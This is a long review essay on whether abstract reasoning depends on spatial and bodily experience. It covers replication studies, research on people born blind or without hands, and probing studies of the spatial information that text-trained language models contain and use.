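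The direction of the link between numbers and space can flip within one experiment. When people imagined the numbers 1 to 11 on a ruler, they responded faster to small numbers with the left hand. When they imagined the same numbers on a clock face, where the small ones are on the right, they responded faster to small numbers with the right hand. Some researchers therefore think that people lay the numbers out in working memory to suit the task. Others propose an explanation without a mental number line, in which people code "left" and "small" as minus and "right" and "large" as plus, and respond faster when the two signs match.

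Researchers also claimed that merely seeing a number shifts attention, so that a small digit in the middle of the screen helps people notice a dot on the left. Colling and colleagues repeated this experiment with 1,105 people in 17 laboratories and reported minuscule effects. Their result doesn't refute the classic effect with two hands, but it removes the best evidence that numbers shift attention through space automatically.

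People show a similar effect when they think about time, though it seems to need prompting. In *Nature and nurture effects on the spatiality of the mental time line*, Anelli, Peters-Founshtein and colleagues (2018) asked people whether events such as Obama's election were in the past or the future. Left-to-right readers took about 1.5 seconds to answer when the left hand meant "past" and about 1.8 seconds when it meant "future". Right-to-left readers were faster with the opposite arrangement, but the difference could have been due to chance.

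A meta-analysis by von Sobbe and colleagues (2019) pooled the published reaction-time studies of this kind. The average effect was moderate (0.46 standard deviations) when people judged time, but indistinguishable from zero when they judged something else, such as whether a sentence about the past made sense. If people automatically placed time on a line in space, the effect should have appeared in both cases. *How time gets spatial* (Scozia, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for numbers. People who pressed a single key for small numbers and for every arrow were no faster on left-pointing arrows than on right-pointing ones. The link between number size and left or right appeared only when the instructions made people attend to number size and arrow direction in the same task.

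In a second paper, *Space is a late heuristic of elapsing time* (2023), the same group tested when the effect arises. Twenty-five people saw a dot for either one second or three, and pressed a left or right key for "short" or "long". On average they were 19 milliseconds faster when "short" was on the left, but this advantage was reliable only in the slowest quarter of responses, where it reached 41 milliseconds. Dots lasting a fraction of a second gave the same pattern. When the dot itself appeared on the left or right of the screen, the effect was larger and started earlier. People can evidently judge a duration quickly without any detectable use of space, but space influences the judgment when the decision takes longer or the display places the dot to one side.

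### Effects that other laboratories could not repeat

Boroditsky's 2001 study of Mandarin is among the most cited in this field. Mandarin speakers often call earlier events "up" and later ones "down". People looked at objects arranged in a row or a column and then judged sentences such as "March comes earlier than April". Mandarin speakers were quicker after columns, and English speakers after rows. Chen (2007) could not reproduce this, and neither could January and Kako (2007) in six attempts with English speakers. Boroditsky and colleagues (2011) accept that the method has given inconsistent results. They used a different task, in which people pressed keys to indicate which of two pictures showed an earlier time, and still found that Mandarin speakers were more likely to treat time as vertical. But the keys were also arranged in space, so this task has the same weakness as the left-and-right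 experiments.

The action-sentence compatibility effect was a main piece of evidence for the idea that understanding language uses the motor system. In the original experiment, people judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from the body. They were faster when the movement matched the one in the sentence, such as moving towards the body for "Art gave you the pen". Morey and colleagues (2022), who included two of the original researchers, Glenberg and Kaschak, ran a preregistered version in 18 laboratories. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the pooled estimate was about zero.

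Movement also failed to change how people think about time. Loeffler, Raab and Cañal-Bruland (2017), in *Does movement influence representations of time and space?*, asked people the question about Wednesday's meeting as they walked forwards, walked backwards or stood still on a treadmill. If the sense of moving into the future comes from walking, forward walkers should have said Friday more often. Across 198 people, the answers were practically the same in all three groups, and the data were about 25 times more likely if walking made no difference than if it did. Some caution is needed because most participants were German speakers answering in English. Earlier studies had shifted people's answers by getting them to imagine movement, so imagining movement may affect how people think about time even if moving doesn't.

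A test of Barsalou's kind of theory had a similar result. If people simulate a scene when they read about it, then after reading about a nail hammered into a wall, they should recognise a picture of a horizontal nail faster than a vertical one. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* reports no convincing evidence of this in nearly 4,000 people.

Some effects have replicated. In *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment with 2,222 people in 12 countries and confirmed that right-handers associate good things with the right and left-handers with the left. Language can't easily explain this difference, because idioms such as "my right-hand man" favour the right for everybody. The body does seem to affect this abstract association, though people don't need to place goodness on one side to reason about it.

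### Maps of things that are not places

The brain evidence that best fits a spatial basis for concepts comes from grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus. Each one fires at many spots as an animal moves around, and the spots form a regular pattern of triangles. The pattern looks the same when rotated by 60 degrees, so a brain scanner can detect its trace in people as a signal that rises and falls six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle.

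Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016) looked for this signal in people who were not navigating. They used pictures of birds whose necks and legs varied in length. Each possible bird is a point on a flat map, with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, so changing these lengths moves the bird across the map in some direction. People who had learned about these birds showed the six-fold signal as they imagined the changes, in much the same brain regions that are active in navigation. The signal was consistent in sessions more than a week apart.

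This suggests that the brain uses one kind of code both for places and for some concepts, but it doesn't show that the concepts depend on seeing or moving. The code might be a general way to organise anything that varies along two continuous dimensions, with physical space only its most familiar use. A system that had never perceived a room could have such a code. The birds are also an easy case, because neck and leg length are visible lengths, and it is much less clear how to lay out "justice" or "if and only if" on such a map. The signal could also be a by-product, like the motor activity that follows the word "kick".

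### Does space accompany abstract thought, help it, or carry it?

Nearly all of these experiments are compatible with any of three roles for space. Spatial processing might be a habit or by-product that accompanies abstract thought without affecting the outcome. It might help, as visual imagery does with some mathematical problems. Or it might be necessary, so that a person could not reason about time or number without it.

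A reaction-time difference cannot show whether people use space to make the judgement or only think of a timeline once the judgement is mostly made. We would expect the 19-millisecond advantage for the left hand in either case. Hauk and Tschentscher recall an older argument by the psychologist John Anderson that behaviour always reflects a representation together with the process that uses it. A theorist can therefore make a pictorial theory and a non-pictorial one predict the same results by changing the assumed process to compensate for the different representation.

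The informative experiment would use magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt a brain region that people need for spatial judgements while they solve problems such as "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cy; who is oldest?" For comparison, researchers would also need to apply pulses to another region and include an equally hard task with no ordering in it.

If performance on the age problems stayed the same, spatial processing would only accompany this kind of reasoning. If people became slower or made more mistakes but could still solve the problems another way, spatial processing would help. If they could no longer order the ages at all, and the control task was unaffected, that would be good evidence that the reasoning depends on spatial processing. Even then, the region might handle order in general rather than space in particular, an ambiguity that also applies to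 the grid cells. Hauk and Tschentscher warn that the pulses can also spread to connected regions.

When Hauk and Tschentscher reviewed the field in 2013, they found hardly any causal evidence that abstract words or arithmetic depend on sensory or motor areas of the brain. Studies of people with brain damage offer some. Patients with damage to these areas sometimes have trouble with concepts, but a review that Hauk and Tschentscher quote describes the problems as "subtle rather than catastrophic". Anelli and colleagues tested 14 patients with left neglect, who tend to ignore the left side of space after a stroke. The patients took about half a second longer to classify future events than past ones, whichever direction they read in, and healthy people showed no such gap. This suggests a causal link, but the researchers had said beforehand that neglect might slow responses to either past or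 future events, so the study was a weak test. The patients also still classified about 90% of the future events correctly.

Few researchers now claim that concepts are only re-run sensations, or that the senses play no part in concepts once a person has learned them. Hauk and Tschentscher expect the senses to contribute a lot to some abilities, such as mental imagery, and hardly at all to others, such as arithmetic. The failed replications have weakened strongly modal theories most, because those theories predicted that sensory and motor activity would routinely affect understanding, and in large samples it often didn't. They have weakened amodal theories less, partly because amodal theories make fewer predictions.

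There is decent evidence that spatial thinking accompanies reasoning about time and number, and it is reasonable to think that it often helps, as drawing timelines and graphs does. There is very little evidence that such reasoning depends on it. The experiments are also limited because nearly all the participants had been seeing and reading since childhood. People blind from birth are a better test of whether at least the visual part is necessary.

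## What people born blind know and how they reason

It would be unethical to raise a child without sight to find out what sight contributes to thought, but comparing people born blind with sighted people comes close to that experiment. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (2012), a review of this research, opens with a passage by Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century scholar in Andalusia, about a man born blind who learns his city well enough to walk through it without a guide but knows colours only from what people tell him. When he gains his sight, he finds nothing that contradicts what he believed. Later philosophers such as Locke and Hume, by contrast, thought that blind people's concepts must be very different from sighted people's.

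Researchers usually recruit people whose blindness comes from the eyes or the optic nerve, not from brain damage. Blind children hear largely the same language as sighted children. If blind people do as well as sighted people on a task, the task doesn't require sight. If they do worse, the reason may be lack of sight, but it may also be schooling or premature birth, a common cause of blindness. Even when scores are equal, blind people may do the task in a different way, because in people born blind some brain areas that normally process sight respond to language instead.

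### Colours, verbs and animals

Some educators in the 1930s thought words like "red" and "sparkle" were empty for blind people. Landau and Gleitman challenged this in 1985 with the case of Kelly, a blind four-year-old. When adults told her to look, she held out her hands. She hid an object in her pocket to stop her mother seeing it. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colours and she couldn't.

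Researchers have since measured what blind adults know by asking them how similar words are in meaning. For colours, the average answers of blind and sighted people form the same wheel, from red through orange and yellow to violet and back to red. But blind people's answers vary more, with some reproducing the wheel and others falling far from it. So people can learn how colours relate to one another without seeing them, but they learn this more reliably by seeing them.

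Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, found no such gap for verbs. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs. They also collected ratings online from 266 other sighted people to see how much sighted people differ among themselves. The blind participants' ratings of visual verbs were indistinguishable from the sighted participants' and varied no more from person to person. Both groups distinguished peeking from staring, and blazing from glowing.

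However, a blind person could learn these distinctions through other senses. In *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, Ostarek and Bottini (2021) point out that the light verbs differ mostly in intensity and steadiness, and that sounds can differ in the same ways. A sudden bang, for example, is like a flash of light. Ostarek and Bottini think colour is a stricter test because no other sense perceives it.

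Animals are a stricter test of what blind people know about appearance, since few people have touched a bear. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. Blind and sighted participants alike ranked elephants and rhinos above cows and bears in size, but the blind participants, unlike the sighted ones, did not rank a bear above a cow. The blind participants relied more on the kind of animal when judging appearance, and they did not seem to know animals' usual colours.

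Blind people's gaps in knowledge of animal colours may come more from what sighted people say than from any limit on learning from words. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*, analysed collections of text and concluded that they are a poor guide to animal colours. People presumably seldom mention a colour their listeners already know. If so, a language model could have the same gap, because it learns from the same kind of sentences.

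Blind people can also miss a fact about colour but understand the principle behind it. Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University asked people to name a common colour for a banana. Only half of the blind participants said yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones, according to the British Psychological Society. But the blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, as the US National Eye Institute reports. Abstract reasoning depends more on such general principles than on facts like the colour of bananas, so this is good evidence that being blind limits people's knowledge of particular facts more than their ability to reason.

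### Knowing about sight without having it

In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers how strongly people experience each of 100 things, such as a goat, a cello or velvet, through each of six senses. On a scale from 0 to 5, the blind group rated sight 4.09 on average and the sighted group rated it 4.36, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The blind group rated touch higher, at 3.35 compared with 2.74 for the sighted group.

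The question was about "people", not "you", because the researchers assumed that blind participants would otherwise rate sight at zero for everything. The equal ratings therefore show that blind people know how much sighted people rely on sight, but not that the two groups think of a goat in the same way. The higher touch ratings suggest that the groups may think of it differently, with blind people's concepts drawing more on touch.

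Gestures are another way to look for differences in how blind and sighted people think about things. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey each word without speaking. The blind participants were as likely as the sighted ones to produce a gesture for things people handle, such as a spoon, but less likely to produce one for animals or for large things such as a bridge. They also drew outlines in the air less often. When participants listed the features of the same things in words, the two groups shared a lot of knowledge but differed in fine detail, especially about animals.

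Understanding metaphors requires more reasoning than any of these tasks does. Conceptual metaphor theory suggests that people understand a "clear" book by re-creating the experience of seeing clearly. If so, people who have never seen should struggle with the phrase. On a rival view, a metaphor is an analogy that maps relations from one subject to another, so a blind person needs to know only that people can make out what they see clearly.

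Minervino, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, tested these predictions in two experiments, each with 20 blind and 20 sighted students in Argentina. The students heard short metaphors and chose the best of three meanings, or said that the phrase made no sense. With familiar visual metaphors, blind students chose the best meaning 84% of the time and sighted students 86%. With new ones that hardly appeared on Google, blind students chose it 72% of the time and sighted students 71%. The blind students were about eight years older on average, which might have hidden a small disadvantage for them.

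The result counts against the idea that visual metaphors require visual experience, though they may still require some other kind. Minervino and colleagues suggest that a blind person could understand "a dense cloud obscured his ideas" by imagining a cloth between a hand and the object it is reaching for. They doubt that this works for all the new metaphors, some of which have no obvious equivalent in touch.

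Brain scans suggest how people might think about things they cannot sense. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, scanned 12 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people while they listened to words. Some words named things blind people can perceive, such as "rain", and others named things people can perceive only by sight, such as "rainbow". In the blind group, an area near the front of the left temporal lobe responded more to words like "rainbow" than to words like "rain". In both groups, parts of the same area responded more to abstract words like "freedom" than to words like "cup". Blind people may therefore think of rainbows partly in the way that everybody thinks of freedom, which nobody can see or touch. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scans show where the brain is active but not what it represents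 there.

### Time and number without sight

Sighted people might have learned to place the past and small numbers on the left by looking at printed pages, calendars and graphs. Bottini, Crepaldi and colleagues (2015), in *Space and Time in the Sighted and Blind*, tested whether a left-to-right timeline develops without sight. Seventeen early-blind people, 16 people who had lost their sight later and 16 sighted people heard Italian words such as "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and pressed a left or right key to classify each word as past or future.

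All three groups answered faster when the left key stood for the past. The advantage was 26 milliseconds for the early-blind group and 20 for the sighted group. When participants crossed their arms, so that the left hand pressed the right key, the early-blind group was still 29 milliseconds faster when the left key, now under the right hand, stood for the past. So early-blind people place time in the space around them rather than on their hands. Bottini and colleagues suggest that they learn this from braille, in which the hand moves from left to right along each line.

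Experiments with numbers gave a different result. With uncrossed hands, early-blind people show the SNARC effect much as sighted people do. But when they compared the size of numbers with crossed hands in an earlier experiment, the effect reversed, and they associated small numbers with the left hand even though it was now on the right. Sighted people and people who had lost their sight later associated small numbers with the left side of space whichever hand was there. When early-blind people judged whether a number was odd or even, the effect did not reverse. Sight therefore seems to influence how people map numbers onto space, but how it does so depends on the task.

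Evidence from deaf people suggests that people may make simple judgements about numbers just as well without associating numbers with space. Buyle, Vencato and Crollen (2022), in *Impact of deafness on numerical tasks implying visuospatial and verbal processes*, compared 21 deaf adults who used sign language with two hearing groups of 20. The deaf adults showed the usual effect of this association when they compared numbers, but not when they judged whether numbers were odd or even. They were not reliably slower or less accurate than the hearing groups at either task.

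Other findings on number are weaker. Salillas, Graná and colleagues (2009), in *Numbers in the Blind's "Eye"*, reported that hearing a small number helped people notice a sound on the left, and hearing a large one helped them notice a sound on the right. The seven early-blind and seven sighted participants showed the same 28-millisecond advantage but different patterns of brain activity. The study adapted an experiment in which Colling and colleagues later found only minuscule effects, so this result from 14 people needs to be repeated before it can count as strong evidence.

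Findings are mixed on whether blind people, like sighted people, place the future in front of them and the past behind. In *The Ego-Moving Metaphor of Time Relies on Visual Experience*, Rinaldi, Vecchi and colleagues (2018) asked people to classify words as past or future by moving a hand backward or forward. Sighted people preferred to move forward for the future and backward for the past, but early-blind people had no such preference. In a questionnaire, sighted people felt that the future was closer than the past, and blind people did not. Rinaldi and colleagues concluded that people need normal visual development to place time on a front-to-back axis.

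Three later experiments with people blind from birth found the opposite. In a reaction-time task, blind participants matched the future with the front and the past with the back, as sighted people did, and they did so again in a naming task in which time was irrelevant. When asked directly where the past and the future were, they were more likely to place the past behind them and the future in front. The researchers argued that walking links movement with other senses as well as sight. Someone walking towards a ringing phone, for example, hears it get louder, and that might be enough to link "ahead" with "later".

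Differences between the participants don't explain the conflicting results. People blind from birth have had less visual experience than people who became blind in their first years, so if the association required sight, they should show it less. Rinaldi and colleagues' negative result comes from one reaction-time method and a questionnaire, and reaction-time effects of this sort are often only tens of milliseconds, which a small sample can easily miss. The positive result appeared with three methods, including a direct question, but the researchers did not preregister the later experiments or put the data in a public archive. On balance, the evidence suggests that people can have a back-to-front timeline without sight, but settling the question would take a larger preregistered experiment using both methods.

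If Rinaldi and colleagues are right, blind people lack one common way of picturing time. But nobody suggests that blind people misunderstand the order of events in time, so whether Rinaldi and colleagues are right matters less for abstract reasoning than it seems.

### Maps and solid shapes

Blindness has its clearest effects on tasks about space. In *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people*, Sigismondi, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the six-fold signal that brain scans pick up from grid cells. They asked 19 early-blind people and 19 blindfolded sighted people to imagine standing on a giant clock face and walking in a straight line from one number to another. Participants then heard a third number and said whether it was on their left or right. The sighted group got 95% right and the blind group 92%.

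The six-fold signal appeared in the sighted group, though only in the left half of the brain, and did not appear in the blind group. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.14), so these results do not establish that the groups differ. This was partly because the signal varied much more among the blind participants.

The blind group did show a four-fold signal, the signal expected from a square pattern rather than the usual hexagonal one. Here the direct comparison was significant (p = 0.003). Sigismondi and colleagues suggest that blind people navigate more from their own point of view and so rely more on the clock's main axes (12 to 6 and 3 to 9). But they tested for a square pattern because the expected one was missing, so another group of blind people would have to show the four-fold signal before we could be confident in it.

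Blind participants were also somewhat less accurate when a researcher led them along paths on a tennis court and asked for the distance and direction back to the starting point. But in the same study, the two groups did about equally well at short arithmetic problems such as 8 + 2 − 4. So a difference in how people map physical space need not show up when they calculate.

*Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* (Gori, Di Gaudio and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Participants explored 3D-printed solids by touch, without seeing them. Each solid had a plane cutting through it, and participants chose the shape of the cut surface from four options. A slanted cut through a cylinder, for example, makes an oval. The study compared 11 early-blind people, eight who became blind at age six or later, five with low vision and 13 sighted people wearing blindfolds.

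In the study's statistical model, early-blind people had an estimated 28% chance of answering correctly (odds of 0.38), compared with about 70% for sighted people (odds of 2.32). Guessing would give 25%. People who became blind later did about as well as the sighted group. The early-blind group also did worse in a comparison of seven early-blind and seven sighted people of similar ages.

Gori and colleagues think that vision in the first years of life calibrates touch, so that people can later transform shapes in their minds. That would explain why people who became blind at six or later kept the ability. The difference could also come from less experience of geometry at school, and the groups were small. The result still supports Chalmers's caution about geometry. Among the abilities in these studies, early sight seems to matter most for working out the shape of a cut through a solid.

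Blind people can do geometry. The French mathematician Bernard Morin, who became blind at six, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out, letting the surface pass through itself but not crease. He could see for his first six years, so his case also fits Gori and colleagues' explanation.

### Arithmetic and advanced mathematics

Mathematics is the best-studied form of abstract reasoning in blind people, and they do well at it. *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*, a review of how the senses shape early development, reports that blind children match or outperform sighted children at counting, mental arithmetic and finding the number halfway between two others. They count on their fingers less often, and some researchers think they make up for this with a better memory for what they hear.

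Kanjlia and colleagues scanned 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people while they solved equations such as 27 − 12 = x. In both groups, the brain area most closely associated with number, a groove in the parietal lobe, was more active for equations than for sentences, and its activity rose as the equations got harder. Blind people also used parts of the visual cortex, where activity rose with difficulty too. The usual brain network for arithmetic therefore develops without visual experience, and people born blind seem to add to it an area that would otherwise process sight.

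*A number-form area in the blind* reports a similar result for written symbols. Sighted people have a small area low in the right temporal lobe that responds strongly to numerals. The researchers used a device that turns shapes into music to let people blind from birth hear the shapes of symbols. In these blind participants, the same area responded more when they treated a symbol as a number than when they did other tasks with it.

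Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene scanned three blind professional mathematicians as they judged whether spoken statements about advanced mathematics and unrelated subjects were true. The mathematical statements activated much the same network as in sighted mathematicians, and also activated the visual cortex.

One of the three blind mathematicians in the study had been blind from birth, and a professional mathematician who has never seen anything is enough to show that advanced mathematics doesn't require sight. The scans also show that this person's brain did not need an entirely different network for mathematics than sighted mathematicians use, though the extra activity in the visual cortex means the method may not be exactly the same. The other two lost their sight in childhood, and three people are far too few to measure an average difference between blind and sighted mathematicians.

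Some evidence points the other way. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers*, a study of visually impaired children, reports that losing sight early changes how children represent numbers. Together with the reversed SNARC effect, this suggests that blind and sighted people may represent numbers differently. However, blind people calculate as accurately as sighted people.

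### People born without hands

People born without hands or arms provide a similar test for action. If understanding "grasp" or following someone else's hand movements requires the brain to rehearse the movement, these people should have trouble. Vannuscorps and Caramazza ran eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. They could perceive, predict, understand and remember other people's arm and hand movements as efficiently as people with typical arms, though individuals varied somewhat.

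Ostarek and Bottini review this research and find more mixed results. In one common task, people see a picture of a rotated hand and say whether it is a left or a right hand. People with hands are slower when the pictured position would be hard for their own hand to reach, which suggests that they imagine moving it. People born without one or both hands typically take about a second longer to answer. Yet several studies found that people born without arms were also slower for the awkward positions, even though they have no hand to imagine moving. Another study found that people without hands had poorer short-term memory for hand postures.

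Being able to make a movement seems to help with some tasks about that movement, but it is not necessary for understanding the action. Ostarek and Bottini point out that people born without hands have watched other people's hands all their lives. They could understand a grasp through sight, just as a blind person could understand a shape through touch.

### What these people still have

People who lack sight or a limb can gain spatial and bodily experience in other ways, which limits what evidence from blindness and missing limbs can show. Blind people feel the edges of a table, put things into boxes, walk towards doors and turn corners. Lakoff and Johnson base time and logic on experiences of paths and containers, which do not require sight. A supporter of conceptual metaphor theory can therefore accept that blind mathematicians reason as well as sighted ones and still say that their reasoning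 grew out of moving and handling things.

Ostarek and Bottini similarly argue that studies of people without hands count against the claim that understanding actions requires people to simulate moving their own hands, but cannot rule out a need for simulation of some kind. Colour avoids this problem because people can perceive it only by sight, but hardly any abstract reasoning depends on it.

People born blind have hands, and people born without hands can usually see, so an ability found in both groups might still require either sight or hands. Or it might depend on something both groups share, such as balance or walking. Both groups also inherit brains that evolved in animals that saw and moved, and much of what the brain uses to process space may develop even when one kind of experience, such as sight, is missing. The number network that Kanjlia and colleagues found in people born blind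 could be an example.

These studies therefore test whether reasoning needs sight, but not whether it needs a body, since every participant had one. A text-only language model has no eyes, hands, movement or inherited brain, so researchers can use one to test the second question, which they can't do with human participants.

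## What language models learn about space and perception from text

People write about the world they live in, so its structure affects which words appear together. Texts mention Lisbon with Madrid more often than with Helsinki, and "crimson" appears in similar sentences to "scarlet". Training a model to predict words therefore rewards it for learning some of this structure, even if it never receives a map or a picture.

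There is strong evidence that text-trained models contain spatial information, but the evidence that they use it well is mixed. Finding the information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Models might also use it differently from people, and there is fairly clear evidence that they do differ.

### How a layout gets into text

Lisbon, Madrid and Barcelona lie almost on a straight line, with Madrid in the middle. Imagine a million passages of text in which each city appears 10,000 times. If the mentions had nothing to do with one another, any two cities would share about 100 passages by chance. But suppose that cities share more passages the closer they are (the counts here are invented):

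| Pair | Distance | Shared passages | Multiple of chance | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon and Madrid | 500 km | 400 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Madrid and Barcelona | 500 km | 400 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Lisbon and Barcelona | 1,000 km | 200 | 2 | 0.69 |

A word-vector model, a simple forerunner of today's language models, gives each word one fixed vector. Training adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two (matching entries multiplied, then added up) is close to the logarithm in the table's last column. The multiple in the table doubles for every 500 km closer two cities are, so suppose that the dot product of a city's vector with itself is the logarithm of 8, or 2.08. The squared distance between two cities' vectors is then 2 × (2.08 − the pair's logarithm), which is 1.39 for each pair of neighbours and 2.77 for Lisbon and Barcelona. The distances are therefore about 1.18 and 1.67.

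On the line through the vectors for Lisbon and Barcelona, the point closest to Madrid's vector is exactly halfway between the two, which is where Madrid lies on the map. No passage had to state where any of the cities is.

Real text is messier. Madrid and Barcelona also share a football rivalry, for instance, which would pull their vectors together whatever the distance. The layout can survive such distortions because so many words carry traces of it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the calendar. How often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics, the circle still came out in the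 right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" go with particular times of year, and the months' links to a handful of such words were enough to rebuild the circle, while their links to number words, which have no season, were not.

Karkada and colleagues also proved that if how often words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name, their vectors must form a regular shape. Evenly spaced things that repeat, such as months, form a loop, and those that don't, such as historical years, form an open curve. For the 48 adjoining US states, the strongest patterns in the vectors vary smoothly across the map. Full language models show much the same shapes as simple word vectors. But text is a poor source of information about things writers seldom mention, such as the colours of animals, which people born blind tend not to know.

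### Reading a map out of a model

In 2009, before modern language models, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics (cited in Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*). In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models partly capture how colours relate to one another in human perception, and later studies found hues arranged as a colour wheel in models' internal representations. Patel and Pavlick reported in 2022 that larger models could link compass directions to positions in a small grid and apply this to other grids. Models have had more trouble with directions from an observer's point of view, as DeepSeek-V3.2's scores on *SpatialText* showed.

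Othello-GPT was a more striking case because its training data contained no words about space, only lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers then used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes its input). The probe could identify the state of the board, though the model's input had never included it. Researchers later did the same with a model trained on chess moves.

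Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places through Llama-2, a family of text-only models, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation between places that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The probe for the largest model scored 0.91 on places it had not trained on. Probes for the year a historical figure died scored 0.84, but probes for places within New York City scored only 0.36, probably because most of those places are obscure.

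A high score might not mean that the model stores where places are. Llama-2 might store only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn the countries' locations from its own training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when they trained the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guesses would give an error of 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when countries were left out. The probe put the missing countries in about the right position relative to the rest, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence that the model itself stores positions.

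Barenholtz repeated the test on the same places with fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each name. These scored between 0.50 and 0.59, compared with about 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2. But placing each town at the average location of its country's places would score about 0.96, so a high score mostly reflects getting the country right. Within countries, the correlation between true and predicted latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for the best-known set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method did worse than guessing the average.

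Language models still had an advantage. Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, which can tell apart two places with the same name. These scored 0.79, but their typical error was about 2,450 km, while Llama-2's was about 760 km, roughly the distance from London to Geneva. Barenholtz concludes that successful probes can't show that language models have a map, but not that the models lack one. The result supports text as a source of spatial knowledge without grounding, because even crude word counts contain rough geographic information.

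Another weakness of probes is that researchers train them on the right answers. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using a simple projection of a model's output vectors that needs no training, and still recovered chronological and geographic order. The order therefore can't come from training a probe, but word associations alone could produce it.

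### Good directions from a bad map

A model can also contain inconsistent spatial information. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated turn-by-turn directions between the pickup and drop-off points of real Manhattan taxi rides, through a network of 4,580 intersections. They then trained models of the same general type as language models to predict the next direction.

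Vafa and colleagues studied models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's current position. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by each model's directions, it bore little resemblance to Manhattan. It had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers introduced detours, the models could no longer find routes reliably.

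Vafa and colleagues use a game to show how a model can make legal moves without understanding the situation. Two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is legal if the chosen column has room left. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board.

They therefore propose stricter tests. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow exactly the same continuations, and two that end at different intersections should differ in at least one, though perhaps only many turns later. By these tests, the taxi models were very far from having learned the street map.

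A rough atlas is still useful if Madrid is 100 km out of place, but one nonexistent street on a street map can spoil every route that uses it. Logic and mathematics are more like street maps in this way, since one invalid step ruins a proof, so the taxi study is relevant to abstract reasoning too.

The taxi result is weak evidence that a model needs senses, however. Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in models trained on Othello games and on logic puzzles, and a logic puzzle contains nothing to see or touch. They also did not compare the taxi models with one that received pictures of the streets. A simpler explanation is that training on next-step prediction rewards getting common cases right, and detours are rare. A language model has more information about streets than the taxi models did, since it is trained on addresses, travel guides and complaints about one-way streets, but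 it may not combine them into a consistent map.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to remove it from the activations, which is called ablation, or alter it, and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2 that track place or date, and intervened on them to check whether the model relies on them. They considered the result strong evidence that it does. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which models use geometric structure of this kind to add numbers and to decide where to break a line of text.

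Nedungadi and colleagues got a more qualified result from models that draw pictures by writing code. Before a model had written any code, a probe could roughly predict from the model's activations which parts of the canvas the drawing would fill. For the two models they examined more closely, though, the probe could predict the layout that the other models also tended to choose for that prompt, but almost nothing about how the model's own drawing would differ from it.

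The researchers then stopped the same two models early in a drawing and edited the coordinates of the latest shape to move it to a part of the canvas the model would have left empty. GLM-4 32B went on drawing 85% of the time when the shape was moved, compared with 44% when it stayed where the model had put it. For Gemma 2 27B, the figures were 41% and 2.5%. So the models respond to where shapes are, and they seem to work out the picture as they go instead of following a finished plan. But the researchers changed only the text, not the activations, so the experiment can't show that the layout found by the probe affected the drawing.

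Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could use layouts that no training text could contain. They assigned common, unrelated words at random to the squares of a 4 × 4 or 5 × 5 grid, then gave the models a long list of words produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares. As the list grew, the models' activations came to mirror the grid, so that words on nearby squares had similar vectors.

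When the models continued the list directly, they reliably gave a word from a neighbouring square. They struggled when the list came in a user's message and they had to reply with the next word, even though their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

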